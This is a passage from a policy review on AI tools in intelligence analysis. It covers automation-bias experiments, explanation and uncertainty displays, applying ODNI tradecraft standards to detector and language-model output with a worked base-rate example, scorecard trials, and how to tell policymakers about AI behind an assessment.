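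In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023 preprint, published 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task similar to the railway yard one. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

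Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those in between, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful.

These figures include every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so they aren't rates of automation bias. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Most therefore had little reason to trust their own judgement, and taking advice was quite sensible if they were guessing.

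In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answer 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. Another comparison in the paper gives lower rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, but a similar ratio.

The cadets were also more excited about AI. The share who agreed that it was exciting, minus the share who disagreed, was about 80 percentage points among cadets and 62 among civilians. Yet the cadets were less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people. Asking how excited people were would therefore have given the wrong idea of which group relied on the advice more.

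Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that the cadets' training may be the reason, though they acknowledge they can't prove this. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets did better on the practice questions, getting 77% right compared with the civilians' 52%. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did better in practice changed their answers less often. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were all volunteers from one institution.

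The cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as justified confidence, but they had assigned right and wrong advice independently of the description, so the adviser described as well tested was no more reliable in the experiment. Considering how well a system has been tested is a good habit if the claims about testing are true. But if a vendor claims extensive testing without giving an error rate for similar images, this habit could lead an analyst to accept more wrong detections.

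Neither experiment explained how the adviser had reached its recommendation, so the results concern reliance on advice and on a one-sentence assurance about testing, not on explanations.

### Explanation as a fit between two people

In 2021, Chris Baber, Emily McCormick and Ian Apperly of the University of Birmingham wrote *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis* for CREST, which Britain's security and intelligence agencies partly fund. The report defines explanation as the process by which two parties establish and maintain common ground. They have to agree on which features of a situation to attend to and why those features are relevant.

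The report distinguishes three levels of relevance. A cluster is a group of features that usually occur together, a belief is a reason why they do, and a policy connects the belief to an action. In the railway yard, long shapes, extra guards and a closed road might form a cluster. The belief would be that troops are guarding a delivery of launchers, and the policy might be to request another satellite image before reporting anything. A heatmap covers only the first level, because it marks features but the analyst still has to work out why they matter.

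The same researchers developed the idea in *A Human-Centered Process Model for Explainable AI* (2022). In their model, the explainer and the listener can each challenge the other's view or try to align it with their own. The explainer might point to a feature or give the reasoning behind it, and the listener might dispute that feature or ask what would follow if it were absent. Their example comes from an exercise for intelligence analysts about boxes travelling by yacht and van. Some reports describe the contents as machine parts or electrical goods, and another mentions white powder. To link these reports, both people need to know the geography of Britain and Brittany and agree that some descriptions could be deliberately misleading. Baber and colleagues argue that few AI systems let the listener challenge an explanation this way.

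The report's guidelines follow from this view of explanation:

- include the relevant causes;
- include the relevant features, given the goals of both parties;
- fit the explanation to what the listener knows and wants;
- involve the listener in the explanation;
- where necessary, give information the listener can act on.

The guidelines are useful because they match explanations to the reader's job. An analyst may need to know why the detector might confuse launchers with wagons, while the person who directs the satellites needs to know which further image would settle the question. However, the guidelines come from theories of communication and reasoning, and the researchers didn't test whether following them makes analysts more accurate.

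The guideline on interaction also needs more care now than it did in 2021. An analyst can question a language model for as long as she likes and will usually get a fluent answer, but the experiments on stated reasoning showed that such an answer may leave out what influenced the model. A conversation can therefore lead her to agree with the model without giving her a better reason to believe its conclusion. It would be safer if she could use the conversation to find evidence, for example by asking for every report that contradicts the claim.

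### Would uncertainty information work better?

An agency could also tell analysts how uncertain the tool's answer is, rather than why the tool gave it. Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, review the research on this and propose interviews with analysts at four US national laboratories. The analysts would describe how they deal with uncertainty and then comment on examples of AI output that express it in different ways. The interviews hadn't taken place when the report appeared in July 2025, so it contains no findings about those analysts.

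Dreslin and Baweja review research that gives some grounds for optimism. In one experiment, an AI assistant for medical data highlighted cases on which experts would probably disagree and presented arguments for the conflicting answers. Experts then reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases. In another experiment, novices said that they slowed down and thought more analytically when they understood how uncertain the predictions were, and they relied on the AI less when it was wrong. Dreslin and Baweja conclude that people benefit most when they learn both how uncertain a system is and why.

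The reason a model is uncertain affects what an analyst should do next. Researchers distinguish between uncertainty that comes from the data, which would remain however good the model was, and uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If a tarpaulin hides the features that separate a launcher from a wagon, the analyst needs another image or another source. If the detector's training images included no railway yards in snow, its developers need more images, and the analyst should give its score less weight until they have them.

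The most relevant study in the review, by Dhami and colleagues in 2025, is about intelligence analysis. It compared verbal expressions of probability with visual ones. According to Dreslin and Baweja, analysts were slightly more sensitive to the verbal expressions but showed poor consistency with every format. Replacing a score of 0.9 with "very likely" or a coloured bar may therefore not be enough to make analysts interpret it the same way.

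Even a well-designed display can't correct an inaccurate confidence score. CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* reports a computer model of decision-making in which, when no other sources were available, the best policy was to accept an AI's recommendation only if its confidence exceeded 94%. Under that rule, the analyst should not accept the launcher detection at 0.9. But the 94% threshold comes from a model, not a trial with analysts, and it would be misleading for a detector whose scores are too high, like the one in the railway yard.

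### Who took part in the experiments

This research includes almost no serving intelligence analysts. Vaccaro and colleagues included experiments with doctors, students and people recruited online. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public, and the West Point cadets were not yet officers. Other researchers have interviewed small groups of working analysts, in one case six from defence intelligence, but interviews show what analysts want from a tool, not whether it improves their decisions.

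The tasks also differ from real work. Each aircraft took seconds to identify and had a correct answer. An all-source analyst may spend days on a judgement that nobody can verify for years. She can consult colleagues and other reports, which could protect her from a wrong detection. But she may also see hundreds of correct detections in a row before a false one, which an experiment with ten rounds can't reproduce. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A good detector could therefore produce more complacency in an agency than in a laboratory.

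The AI in these experiments is also old or imaginary. Vaccaro and colleagues' collection ends in June 2023, and the adviser in the 2025 aircraft task was only a description on a screen. None of this research measured how analysts respond to a current language model that writes a well-argued paragraph with citations. Fluent text would probably be at least as persuasive as a highlighted image, but the size of the effect is unknown.

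The experiments show that explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice and that self-reported trust does not measure benefit. They cannot establish what share of false detections an agency's own analysts would accept.

### Making it cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. They argue that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. If using it to check the AI takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the AI's answer unchecked.

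In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Their overreliance on the AI depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money they could earn by being right. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made a wrong answer much easier to spot. In a difficult maze, for instance, checking whether a suggested route hits a wall takes far less effort than finding a route.

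Anyone can check a route through a maze by following it. Most intelligence questions have no such simple test, and no explanation can make it that easy to verify, for example, that launchers have arrived. But many smaller claims are easier to check. An analyst can check whether a report mentions Tuesday, whether a shape is 18 metres long, or whether two informants heard a story from the same person, provided the tool takes her straight to the evidence.

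Suppose a model's summary contains forty claims, each with a citation. If the analyst needs three minutes to find and read each cited passage, checking them all takes two hours, and with a deadline that afternoon she will probably check only a few. If the software shows each passage beside the claim that cites it and she needs 20 seconds for each, she can finish in less than 15 minutes. Showing stored pictures of launchers and wagons beside the four shapes would likewise make the detector's output quicker to check.

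The evidence on checking also suggests that analysts may make better decisions if they don't see the tool's answer immediately. Marusich and colleagues describe ways to make people think before accepting advice, such as asking them to decide first, delaying the advice or showing it only on request. They cite experiments in which these methods improved decisions and in which people missed fewer targets when they searched an image before seeing the computer's suggestions. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others did. The methods also take time, so an agency could use them for the four shapes in the railway yard but not for millions of intercepted calls.

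People need to check a tool most closely when it is good but not perfect. In a road traffic experiment that Baber and colleagues describe, participants compared their own answers with a computer's suggestions. When the computer was right more than 80% of the time, they had to examine each suggestion more closely than they would have with an unreliable computer or a perfect one. They often failed to notice that the computer was referring to a different ramp. Software could have prevented some of those mistakes by showing the two ramp numbers together and marking the difference. A summariser could similarly show the place and date in each cited report next to those in its own sentence, so that an analyst would see at once if a report concerned a different railway yard.

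An agency could test such a display before adopting it. It would give serving analysts real past reporting with planted errors, assign the old and new displays at random, and record how many errors the analysts caught, how many correct claims they rejected and how long they took. The planted errors should be rare, because analysts who expect frequent errors will check more carefully than usual.

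## How can reviewers apply tradecraft standards to machine output?

A display that shows each claim beside its evidence would help reviewers too, because they have even less information than analysts. The reviewer of the railway-yard draft has the text, the endnotes and whatever the analyst attached, but he hasn't seen the tools run. He has to check the draft against the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203, which ODNI wrote for human authors. If a paragraph puzzles him, he can ask the analyst how she reached her judgement, but he can't question a detector, and a language model's answer may leave out what influenced it. So he has to know what evidence to ask for.

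### What to ask for under each standard

**Sources and methods.** For the launcher detection, the reviewer should ask for the details that Standard 206-01 requires for public and commercial material, especially the detector's error record on railway yards. ODNI's list of factors that affect source quality includes possible deception, so he should also ask whether anyone has tested the detector on decoys. McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst who was then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, warns in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that analysts may not know when or how someone used AI to produce the findings they rely on. If software translated the intercepted call and nobody labelled the transcript, the analyst will cite it as an ordinary transcript. The reviewer can't discover this from the draft, so he needs processing records that stay attached to each item.

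**Uncertainty.** The reviewer needs the detector's two error rates, an estimate of how common launchers are in the scenes it searched, and the evidence behind these figures. The worked case below shows why the detector's own score can't replace them.

**Information, assumptions and judgements.** A product should keep these three apart, but a language model can merge them in a single sentence. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A summary that he drove "evasively" replaces three observations with a judgement, and it also assumes that he was trying to lose the team rather than find an address. McMahon proposes these tests for a generative tool:

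- It cites its source documents, so that the analyst can recreate the finding.
- It marks what it has taken directly from a document, for instance with quotation marks.
- It can report facts without characterising them.
- Where it does characterise them, it makes this explicit and cites a basis, such as a document that defines counter-surveillance.
- Its assumptions are consistent with one another and change with new information, such as a report that somebody else was driving.
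- It keeps to the format that separates information, assumptions and judgements.
- Its judgements are plausible and fit the evidence.

A reviewer can apply the first two tests by opening the documents. The others are harder to apply, because a model can write a tidy list of assumptions that omits the one that shaped its answer. The reviewer can ask the analyst which assumption the judgement depends on most and whether the judgement would hold without it.

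The standard also has no obvious place for a detector's output. The photograph is underlying intelligence, and the statement that launchers have arrived is the analyst's judgement. The label "launcher" is a conclusion from the photograph, but no analyst drew it. It would be safest to treat the label as a judgement and attribute it to the detector, as in "Software labelled four covered shapes as launchers." The analyst can then state separately whether she agrees.

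**Alternatives.** McMahon wants a generative tool's alternatives to pass the same tests as its main judgement. The tool should also explain whether each one is weaker because of its evidence, its assumptions or its analysis. A detector can't do this. It may score a shape 0.9 for "launcher" and 0.07 for "wagon", but both numbers come from the same photograph and network, and it has no label for an exercise or a deception. A language model, by contrast, can produce ten alternatives in seconds, so the reviewer should ask which of them anyone has sought evidence for or against, and what they found.

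McMahon chose these two standards because testing them would take only a simple tool and a sample set of documents. He recommends running this test and thinks AI tools "may well" be able to pass, but he reports no results.

To check relevance, the reviewer should compare the customer's original question with the analyst's prompt. If a policymaker asked whether a brigade could fire missiles this month and the analyst asked the model for a summary of rail deliveries, the model may have produced a good summary that doesn't answer the policymaker's question.

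Clear prose is a weak sign of sound reasoning because a model can produce it on any subject. ODNI expects a product to acknowledge significant contrary information, so the reviewer should ask what the analyst did to find reports that contradict the draft. The reviewer can also ask the analyst to defend the argument without the tool.

Under tradecraft standards, a product should explain how new information or different reasoning led to a new judgement. With AI, a judgement can also change because someone updated the software or because a language model answered the same prompt differently. To check for these causes, the reviewer can ask for last month's images to be run through the updated image detector, and for the prompt to be run several times. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), which evaluated language models on intelligence about cyber threats, ran each input three times and reported only items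 that appeared in at least two runs. Agreement between runs shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct, since a model can make the same mistake each time.

**Accuracy.** Nobody knows when a forecast is released whether it will prove correct. Much of ODNI's text on accuracy concerns clear and precise wording, which lets someone check the judgement later. The reviewer should ask how the tool has performed on past cases and who will record the outcome of this one.

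**Visual information.** A red box that a model draws around a tarpaulin in a photograph is a judgement, and ODNI applies its other tradecraft standards to analytic content in visuals. According to an opinion article on tradecraft in The Cipher Brief, very high-quality visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. The reviewer should see the photograph without the box, and the caption should state how often such boxes are right.

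### How likely is a launcher when the detector reports one?

Suppose an agency runs its detector over 10,000 scenes, 200 of which contain a launcher. The detector flags 180 of those and 490 scenes that contain no launcher. For simplicity, every flag has a score near 0.9.

| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

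Only 180 of the detector's 670 flags are right, or about 27%, even though it finds 90% of the launchers and raises a false alarm in just 5% of the scenes without one. In Directive 203's terms, a flagged scene is therefore "unlikely" to contain a launcher, however high the detector's score.

The flags are mostly wrong because scenes without launchers are so much more common. If r is the share of launchers that the detector finds, f is the share of other scenes that it flags by mistake, and p is the share of all scenes that contain a launcher, then:

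share of flags that are right = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

With r at 0.90 and f at 0.05, the result depends heavily on p:

| Scenes with a launcher | Flags that are right | Term in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 27% | unlikely |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | likely |
| 1 in 7 | 75% | likely |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | very likely |

The third row would explain why 75% of the detector's flags were right in testing. In a test set of 1,400 images with 200 launchers, the detector would find 180 and raise 60 false alarms, so 180 of its 240 flags would be right. The detector and its error rates are the same in the search as in the test, but launchers are rarer.

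After the test, developers could recalibrate the detector to show 0.75 instead of 0.9. The corrected score would match the test results, but in the search of 10,000 scenes the detector would still show 0.75 for flags that are right 27% of the time. A detector is therefore calibrated only for scenes like those its developers checked.

Anyone who knows r and f can use the formula to correct for rarer launchers. A change in how the scenes look is harder to correct for, because it changes r and f themselves. If snow cut the share of launchers found to 70% and doubled the false alarm rate to 10%, the detector would flag 140 launchers and 980 other scenes. Only 12.5% of its flags would be right, so any given flag would be "very unlikely" to be a launcher. To calculate this, the developers would need snowy images with known answers, because the desert test doesn't measure r and f in snow.

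Tests of text tools can also differ from field use. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) criticises earlier tests for using sentences or short paragraphs. The language models it tested did not do well on 350 real reports, which averaged about 3,000 words. Models have improved since then, but a reviewer should still ask whether the documents used to test a tool were as long and untidy as the analyst's.

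Developers often call a score like 0.9 the detector's "confidence", but in Directive 203 that word refers to the basis for a judgement, not the likelihood of an event. The analyst could write, "It is unlikely that this scene contains a launcher. We have high confidence in this assessment." High confidence would be reasonable if the error rates came from thousands of scenes like this one. If they came from 40 pictures of desert airfields, the likelihood could still be 27%, but her confidence should be low.

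A flag that is right 27% of the time can be a good lead, since it makes a launcher about 13 times as likely as in a random scene. Other evidence can raise the probability further. Suppose calls like the one between the two supply officers are five times as common when launchers are arriving as when they aren't. The odds after the flag are 180 to 490. The call multiplies them by five, to 900 to 490, which is a probability of about 65%, so the analyst may write "likely". This holds only if the call and the flag are independent. If a delivery of tanker wagons would produce both the call and the false alarm, 65% is too high. The factor of five is also the analyst's estimate, so she should state it as an assumption.

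If the draft instead claims that a yard contains no launchers, the reviewer needs the table's second row. Of the 9,330 unflagged scenes, 20 (about 0.2%) contain a launcher. But those 20 scenes account for a tenth of all the launchers, which may matter more to a commander than the low percentage.

The reviewer can't tell from a single outcome whether the estimate was sound. If the flagged scene turns out to contain a launcher, "unlikely" was not necessarily wrong, because that happens in 180 of 670 cases. An agency can check the calibration of its analysts only by collecting many judgements. Of the events they called "likely", between 55% and 80% should have happened.

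### Scoring the tool instead of the report

An agency could also assess a tool once, before analysts use it, and give the result to every reviewer. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) applies the nine standards to AI systems in this way. It came out of a 2019 public-private programme that ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supported. Under the scoring in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021), an evaluator gives the system 0 ("poor"), 1 ("fair"), 2 ("good") or 3 ("excellent") on each standard. A 3 means the system can meet the standard, and a 0 means it provides no information for doing so.

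Blasch and colleagues illustrate this with three notional scorecards. A tool called ACT, which links chat messages to objects tracked on video, gets 3 for sourcing and accuracy but 0 for alternatives. They accept the 0 because real-time reporting leaves analysts little time for alternatives. They let users decide what scores are acceptable. WATCHMAN, which combines many kinds of text and imagery, gets 2 for uncertainty and accuracy and 3 for everything else.

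The reasons for the scores are less convincing than the format. WATCHMAN scores 3 for alternatives because it provides its "top 20 assessments", and 3 for logical argument because it uses a type of Bayesian statistics. But a ranked list of 20 answers doesn't explain why 19 of them are less persuasive. ACT gets the highest score for accuracy because users can verify its results visually, but its scorecard contains no error rate, so a reviewer who received only these scores couldn't work out how often a flag was right.

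*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) tested whether systems that do well on the scorecard also earn more trust and improve performance. Two of the scorecard's developers, Blasch and Sung, were co-authors, and DHS funded the work. The researchers built two versions of each of two tools, one designed to score high on the nine standards and one to score low, and randomly assigned participants to a version. Afterwards, participants rated the tool on each standard from 1 to 4 and answered questionnaires about trust.

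The first tool, Facewise, compared a passenger's identity photograph with a live one. The high-scoring version added a confidence figure, a check of the document's expiry date and a page of details about the system. The researchers excluded six participants, leaving 146 airport security officers, 73 with each version. The officers judged 80 pairs of faces, half of them difficult. They decided first, then saw the tool's answer and could change their own.

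The second tool, READIT, summarised and grouped documents. Twenty-three DHS intelligence analysts used it to investigate a terrorist threat in an invented city and had about an hour to write a 250-word report. The documents included false leads. Four researchers scored the reports against the known answer.

| | Facewise, high | Facewise, low | READIT, high | READIT, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
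| Total rating on the nine standards (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust, first questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust, second questionnaire | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | report score 2.82 | report score 3.33 |

The high-scoring versions got clearly better ratings on the standards, but the effect on trust was weaker. Of the four comparisons in the table, only Facewise's on the first questionnaire was statistically significant, although READIT users also gave significantly higher answers to the part of the second questionnaire about the tool's purpose. Performance didn't differ significantly for either tool. Officers with the fuller version of Facewise took two seconds longer per decision. Analysts with the fuller version of READIT wrote slightly worse reports on average, but with groups of 11 and 12, that difference could easily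 be chance.

In the READIT trial, people who rated a tool highly on the tradecraft standards also tended to trust it, and the ratings accounted for about 60% of the variation in trust. But the same people gave both answers after the same session, so a general liking for the tool could have raised both. The researchers didn't test whether people trusted the tools more when the tools were right, and they acknowledge that high ratings need not mean better performance.

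Facewise's confidence figure shows how a feature can satisfy a standard without giving a reviewer what he needs. The software measured the mathematical distance d between the two faces, compared it with a threshold t, divided the gap by a scaling factor s and converted the result with the normal distribution, roughly:

confidence = Φ( |d − t| / s )

A pair far from the threshold therefore got a figure near 100%. As Salehi and colleagues describe it, the calculation doesn't include a check of how often the tool was right at each level of confidence. The same calculation supplied the "alternatives", which were the probability that the faces matched and the probability that they didn't. Officers rated the fuller version higher on both uncertainty and alternatives. But the underlying algorithm, which had been 95% accurate on its original test data, was only about 60% accurate on the difficult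 pairs.

The scorecard is still useful as a list of things to request from a developer. *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a companion paper, turns it into a step-by-step design process for such tools. But the trials don't justify checking a detection less carefully when the detector has a high score.

### Would two reviewers agree?

Even with all this evidence, two reviewers may judge the same draft differently. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) measured how consistently people apply the standards. Fifteen people with graduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays spent two hours aligning their scoring, then each rated the same 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. They used ODNI's own scale, which rates most standards from "poor" to "excellent". The study left out the standard on change because there were no earlier reports to compare with.

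Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement between raters on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from real differences between the reports. A single rater's scores reached 0.366, which counts as poor. Averaging two raters' scores raised this to 0.498, averaging three raised it to 0.608, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.897. The standard on visuals caused much of the disagreement, and without it the average of three raters reached 0.759. They conclude that a reliable evaluation needs at least three people.

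Experienced reviewers might be more consistent than these raters, who had never used the standards before. But real intelligence problems are harder than the invented ones, which came with all the information needed to solve them. The raters' agreement also doesn't show that their scores were right, since all three could have rewarded the same wrong things.

The raters' complaints suggest this could happen. They found the scale rewarded the presence of a feature more than its quality, and one said it gave marks for "just putting headings and separating information". A language model can add such headings to any text. Another noted that a report that gave a probability without explaining it was rated "fair", while one that explained it badly lost marks. An analyst who reports the detector's error rate but makes a mistake in the calculation could therefore score lower than one who omits it.

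Using a language model as the reviewer would solve part of this problem, because it doesn't get tired and could apply the same checklist to every draft. The CIA already plans to have AI assistants compare drafts with the standards. But Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from an Air Force unit, asks how to verify that language models themselves comply with Directive 203.

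Recent work on automated review comes mainly from cyber security. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) is about using language models to evaluate reports from security operations centres, which watch computer networks for attacks. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a model checked its own text for political balance and factual consistency before finishing it, which improved quality on topics prone to bias. However, the survey found only one study that rigorously evaluated the quality of AI-written reports. In that study, no model produced acceptable reports on complex questions, such as who was behind an attack. None of the surveyed papers tested whether AI support made decisions more accurate, faster or better calibrated.

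An agency could run its own trial by planting faults in real drafts, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim or a detector score converted directly into "very likely". It would then count how many faults the model and a panel of three reviewers each found, and how often each objected to sound passages. Running one model three times wouldn't replace three reviewers, because all three runs would share blind spots. For the same reason, an agency shouldn't rely on the model that drafted a report to review it.

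### Tighten the standards or loosen them?

McMahon wants ODNI to add a clause to the objectivity section of Directive 203 to make clear who is responsible for the analysis. His draft would require analysts who use generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment". It would also require them to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence, and to follow the IC's ethics framework and their agency's AI policies.

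Directive 505 has since made staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI, so part of McMahon's proposal is already in force. His clause would add a duty to explain the judgement, and it would sit in the document that reviewers use. But it covers only generative tools, and he deliberately limits it to assessments and judgements rather than the data that AI has processed, so it would not cover the railway-yard detector. Reviewers would also struggle to verify that an analyst had reached a judgement independently of the tool. McMahon cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own. An analyst who wrote down her view before opening the tool would at least have a record to show the reviewer.

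The Cipher Brief's article would go further by extending the standards to data inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and by building them into the AI tools themselves. But it also warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", and objects that relevance to the decision-maker is only the fifth of the nine standards. It argues that AI makes it feasible to test competing hypotheses on a large scale, which used to take analysts a lot of time.

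A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that the standards work. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that influential insiders set the norms of good tradecraft without systematically testing them, and that some current practices may make analysis worse. If they are right, applying the same standards more strictly to AI could add work without improving accuracy. This criticism applies more to structured techniques and rating scales than to the detector's error rate, because anyone can calculate how that rate affects the launcher estimate.

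Military analysts object that the standards take too long to apply. In *Analytic Standards in the Context of Military Intelligence*, Duffield, a Royal Air Force officer, points out that planning and carrying out a mission can take less than 24 hours, and that only one analyst may be on shift. If a reliable review needs three raters, each product needs at least four people, including its author. Duffield prefers the approach of the US Air Force, which asks analysts to cite sources "when feasible," ties timeliness to the mission-planning cycle, and accepts an analyst's existing knowledge in place of full references in fast-moving situations. He would accredit the analyst as well as the product.

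That solution works less well for AI, because accreditation shows that an analyst can interpret a photograph, but not that the detector works in snow. If a unit skips the review of individual products, someone would first need to test the detector on the terrain where the unit operates. The analyst could then look up the result in seconds.

In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and readability can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely cause immediate errors. Reviewers who check one draft at a time would therefore probably miss the harm.

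Both sides have a point, and their demands conflict less than they seem to. Software can record a detector's version, a prompt and an error rate without taking up the analyst's time, so agencies could require this evidence even for urgent reports. Explaining alternatives and assumptions takes human effort, so the case for adjusting the standard to the deadline is stronger there.

New wording would also achieve little where agencies don't carry out the existing reviews. Directive 203 requires each agency to evaluate its products regularly and report to ODNI every year. But the Defense Department's Inspector General found that US Cyber Command had no internal programme for evaluating its analytic products after the pandemic interrupted its evaluation board's work. The department had never formally required combatant commands to hold such boards. During the pandemic, new analysts at Cyber Command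 and three military intelligence centres received no training in the nine standards.

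## What should policymakers be told about AI behind an assessment?

Once the railway-yard report passes review, it goes to a policymaker who may have five minutes to read it before deciding whether to move troops. Directive 505 requires that recipients be told when AI has substantially influenced the data they receive. But a policymaker who reads "AI-assisted" at the top of a page still doesn't know whether to believe the report less.

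### What senior officials asked for

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares all-source assessments for the government, and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of this problem. Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, worked on it for seven months from June 2023. The resulting paper, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts, assessment staff and other officials. The researchers also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented threat to an election. The assessments in the exercise relied on a made-up but technically plausible classification system.

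The officials examined these assessments much more closely than they normally examine intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose results nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources, open or secret, to support the findings. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to work out its cause. They would therefore have let an AI finding start an investigation, but not justify a high-stakes action by itself. In the railway yard case, they might have accepted the detector's report as a reason to order another satellite image, but they would probably have been more sceptical of a model that explained why the launchers were there.

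Their distinction between events and causes makes sense, because developers can test a detector on thousands of images with known answers but can rarely test explanations of a government's motives this way. Reported events can still be wrong, though. In the search of 10,000 scenes, only 27% of the launcher detector's flags were correct. Corroboration can also mislead, since software may have translated the intercepted call.

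The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how developers had trained and evaluated the models. People with technical expertise led the discussion, which excluded the others from parts of it. One official "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

This was a single exercise with 16 people, and Hughes and colleagues note that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The exercise also tested what made officials comfortable, not whether they reached better decisions.

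### When to mention AI, and in how much detail

Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that a final product usually needs to state only that AI was used, since the analyst is responsible for taking its error rates into account. Hughes and colleagues want the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to set a threshold for mentioning AI at all. They say that at one extreme, where AI only helped to check one source against another, mentioning it could distract the reader. At the other extreme, where an error in the AI's output would invalidate the whole assessment, the reader needs to know that AI was used.

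An agency could turn this into a test by asking what the judgement would be without the AI's output. On the earlier estimates for the railway yard, the intercepted call alone would raise the probability of launchers from 2% to about 9%, which is "very unlikely" in Directive 203's terms. Adding the detector's flag raises it to about 65%, or "likely". The judgement depends on the detector, so the policymaker should be told about it. If the analyst later recognises the launchers herself in a sharper photograph, the main text can leave the detector out, although Directive 505 may still require a notice.

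This test doesn't cover software that decides what analysts look at. In June 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said that computer vision processes images before analysts see them and helps analysts know which ones to examine, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. If every such use had to be mentioned, almost all imagery reports would mention one and readers would soon ignore it. But suppose a report states that there are no launchers elsewhere in the region, and analysts examined only images chosen by software that misses one launcher in ten. The policymaker should be told that software chose the images and how often it misses launchers.

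Hughes and colleagues propose standard terms for AI's limitations and a way to simplify the technical details. The analyst would start with details such as precision, recall and the origin of the training data, reduce them to the model's accuracy and historic consistency, and then combine those two into a single rating of "statistical confidence". She would use this rating to help choose the terms for likelihood and confidence in the assessment. One interviewee thought that if a report required any skill to interpret, "it has gone wrong".

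The simplification can mislead when a rating from one use is applied to another. The launcher detector's flags were right far less often in the wider search than in testing, so a rating based on the test would overstate their reliability in the search. The analyst therefore needs to work out the rating for each use.

Hughes and colleagues also recommend presenting information in layers. Any policymaker should be able to understand the assessment, while those with more expertise could ask for details of the system's performance, perhaps in a technical annex. This would have suited the officials who wanted to discuss training methods. But a policymaker who knows little about AI may not know what to ask for, so anything that could change the decision has to be in the assessment itself.

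An annex could also preserve some of the analyst's reasoning. A Cipher Brief article on what should follow the intelligence cycle points out that the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed are usually left out of the finished report. It proposes a searchable, auditable log of this work. Few policymakers would have time to read the log, but their staff could use it to follow up a doubtful claim.

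Some policymakers will need help understanding statistics. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, prime minister during the pandemic, had struggled with statistics and graphs. They recommend basic AI training for policymakers and their staff, and short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. Chief scientific advisers from across government would contribute to the briefings.

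General training in AI could backfire. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a moderate knowledge of AI changed their answers most often, though not always for the worse. Telling a policymaker that the detector behind an assessment confuses launchers with tanker wagons would probably be more useful than explaining how neural networks learn.

### How one agency marks machine-made reports

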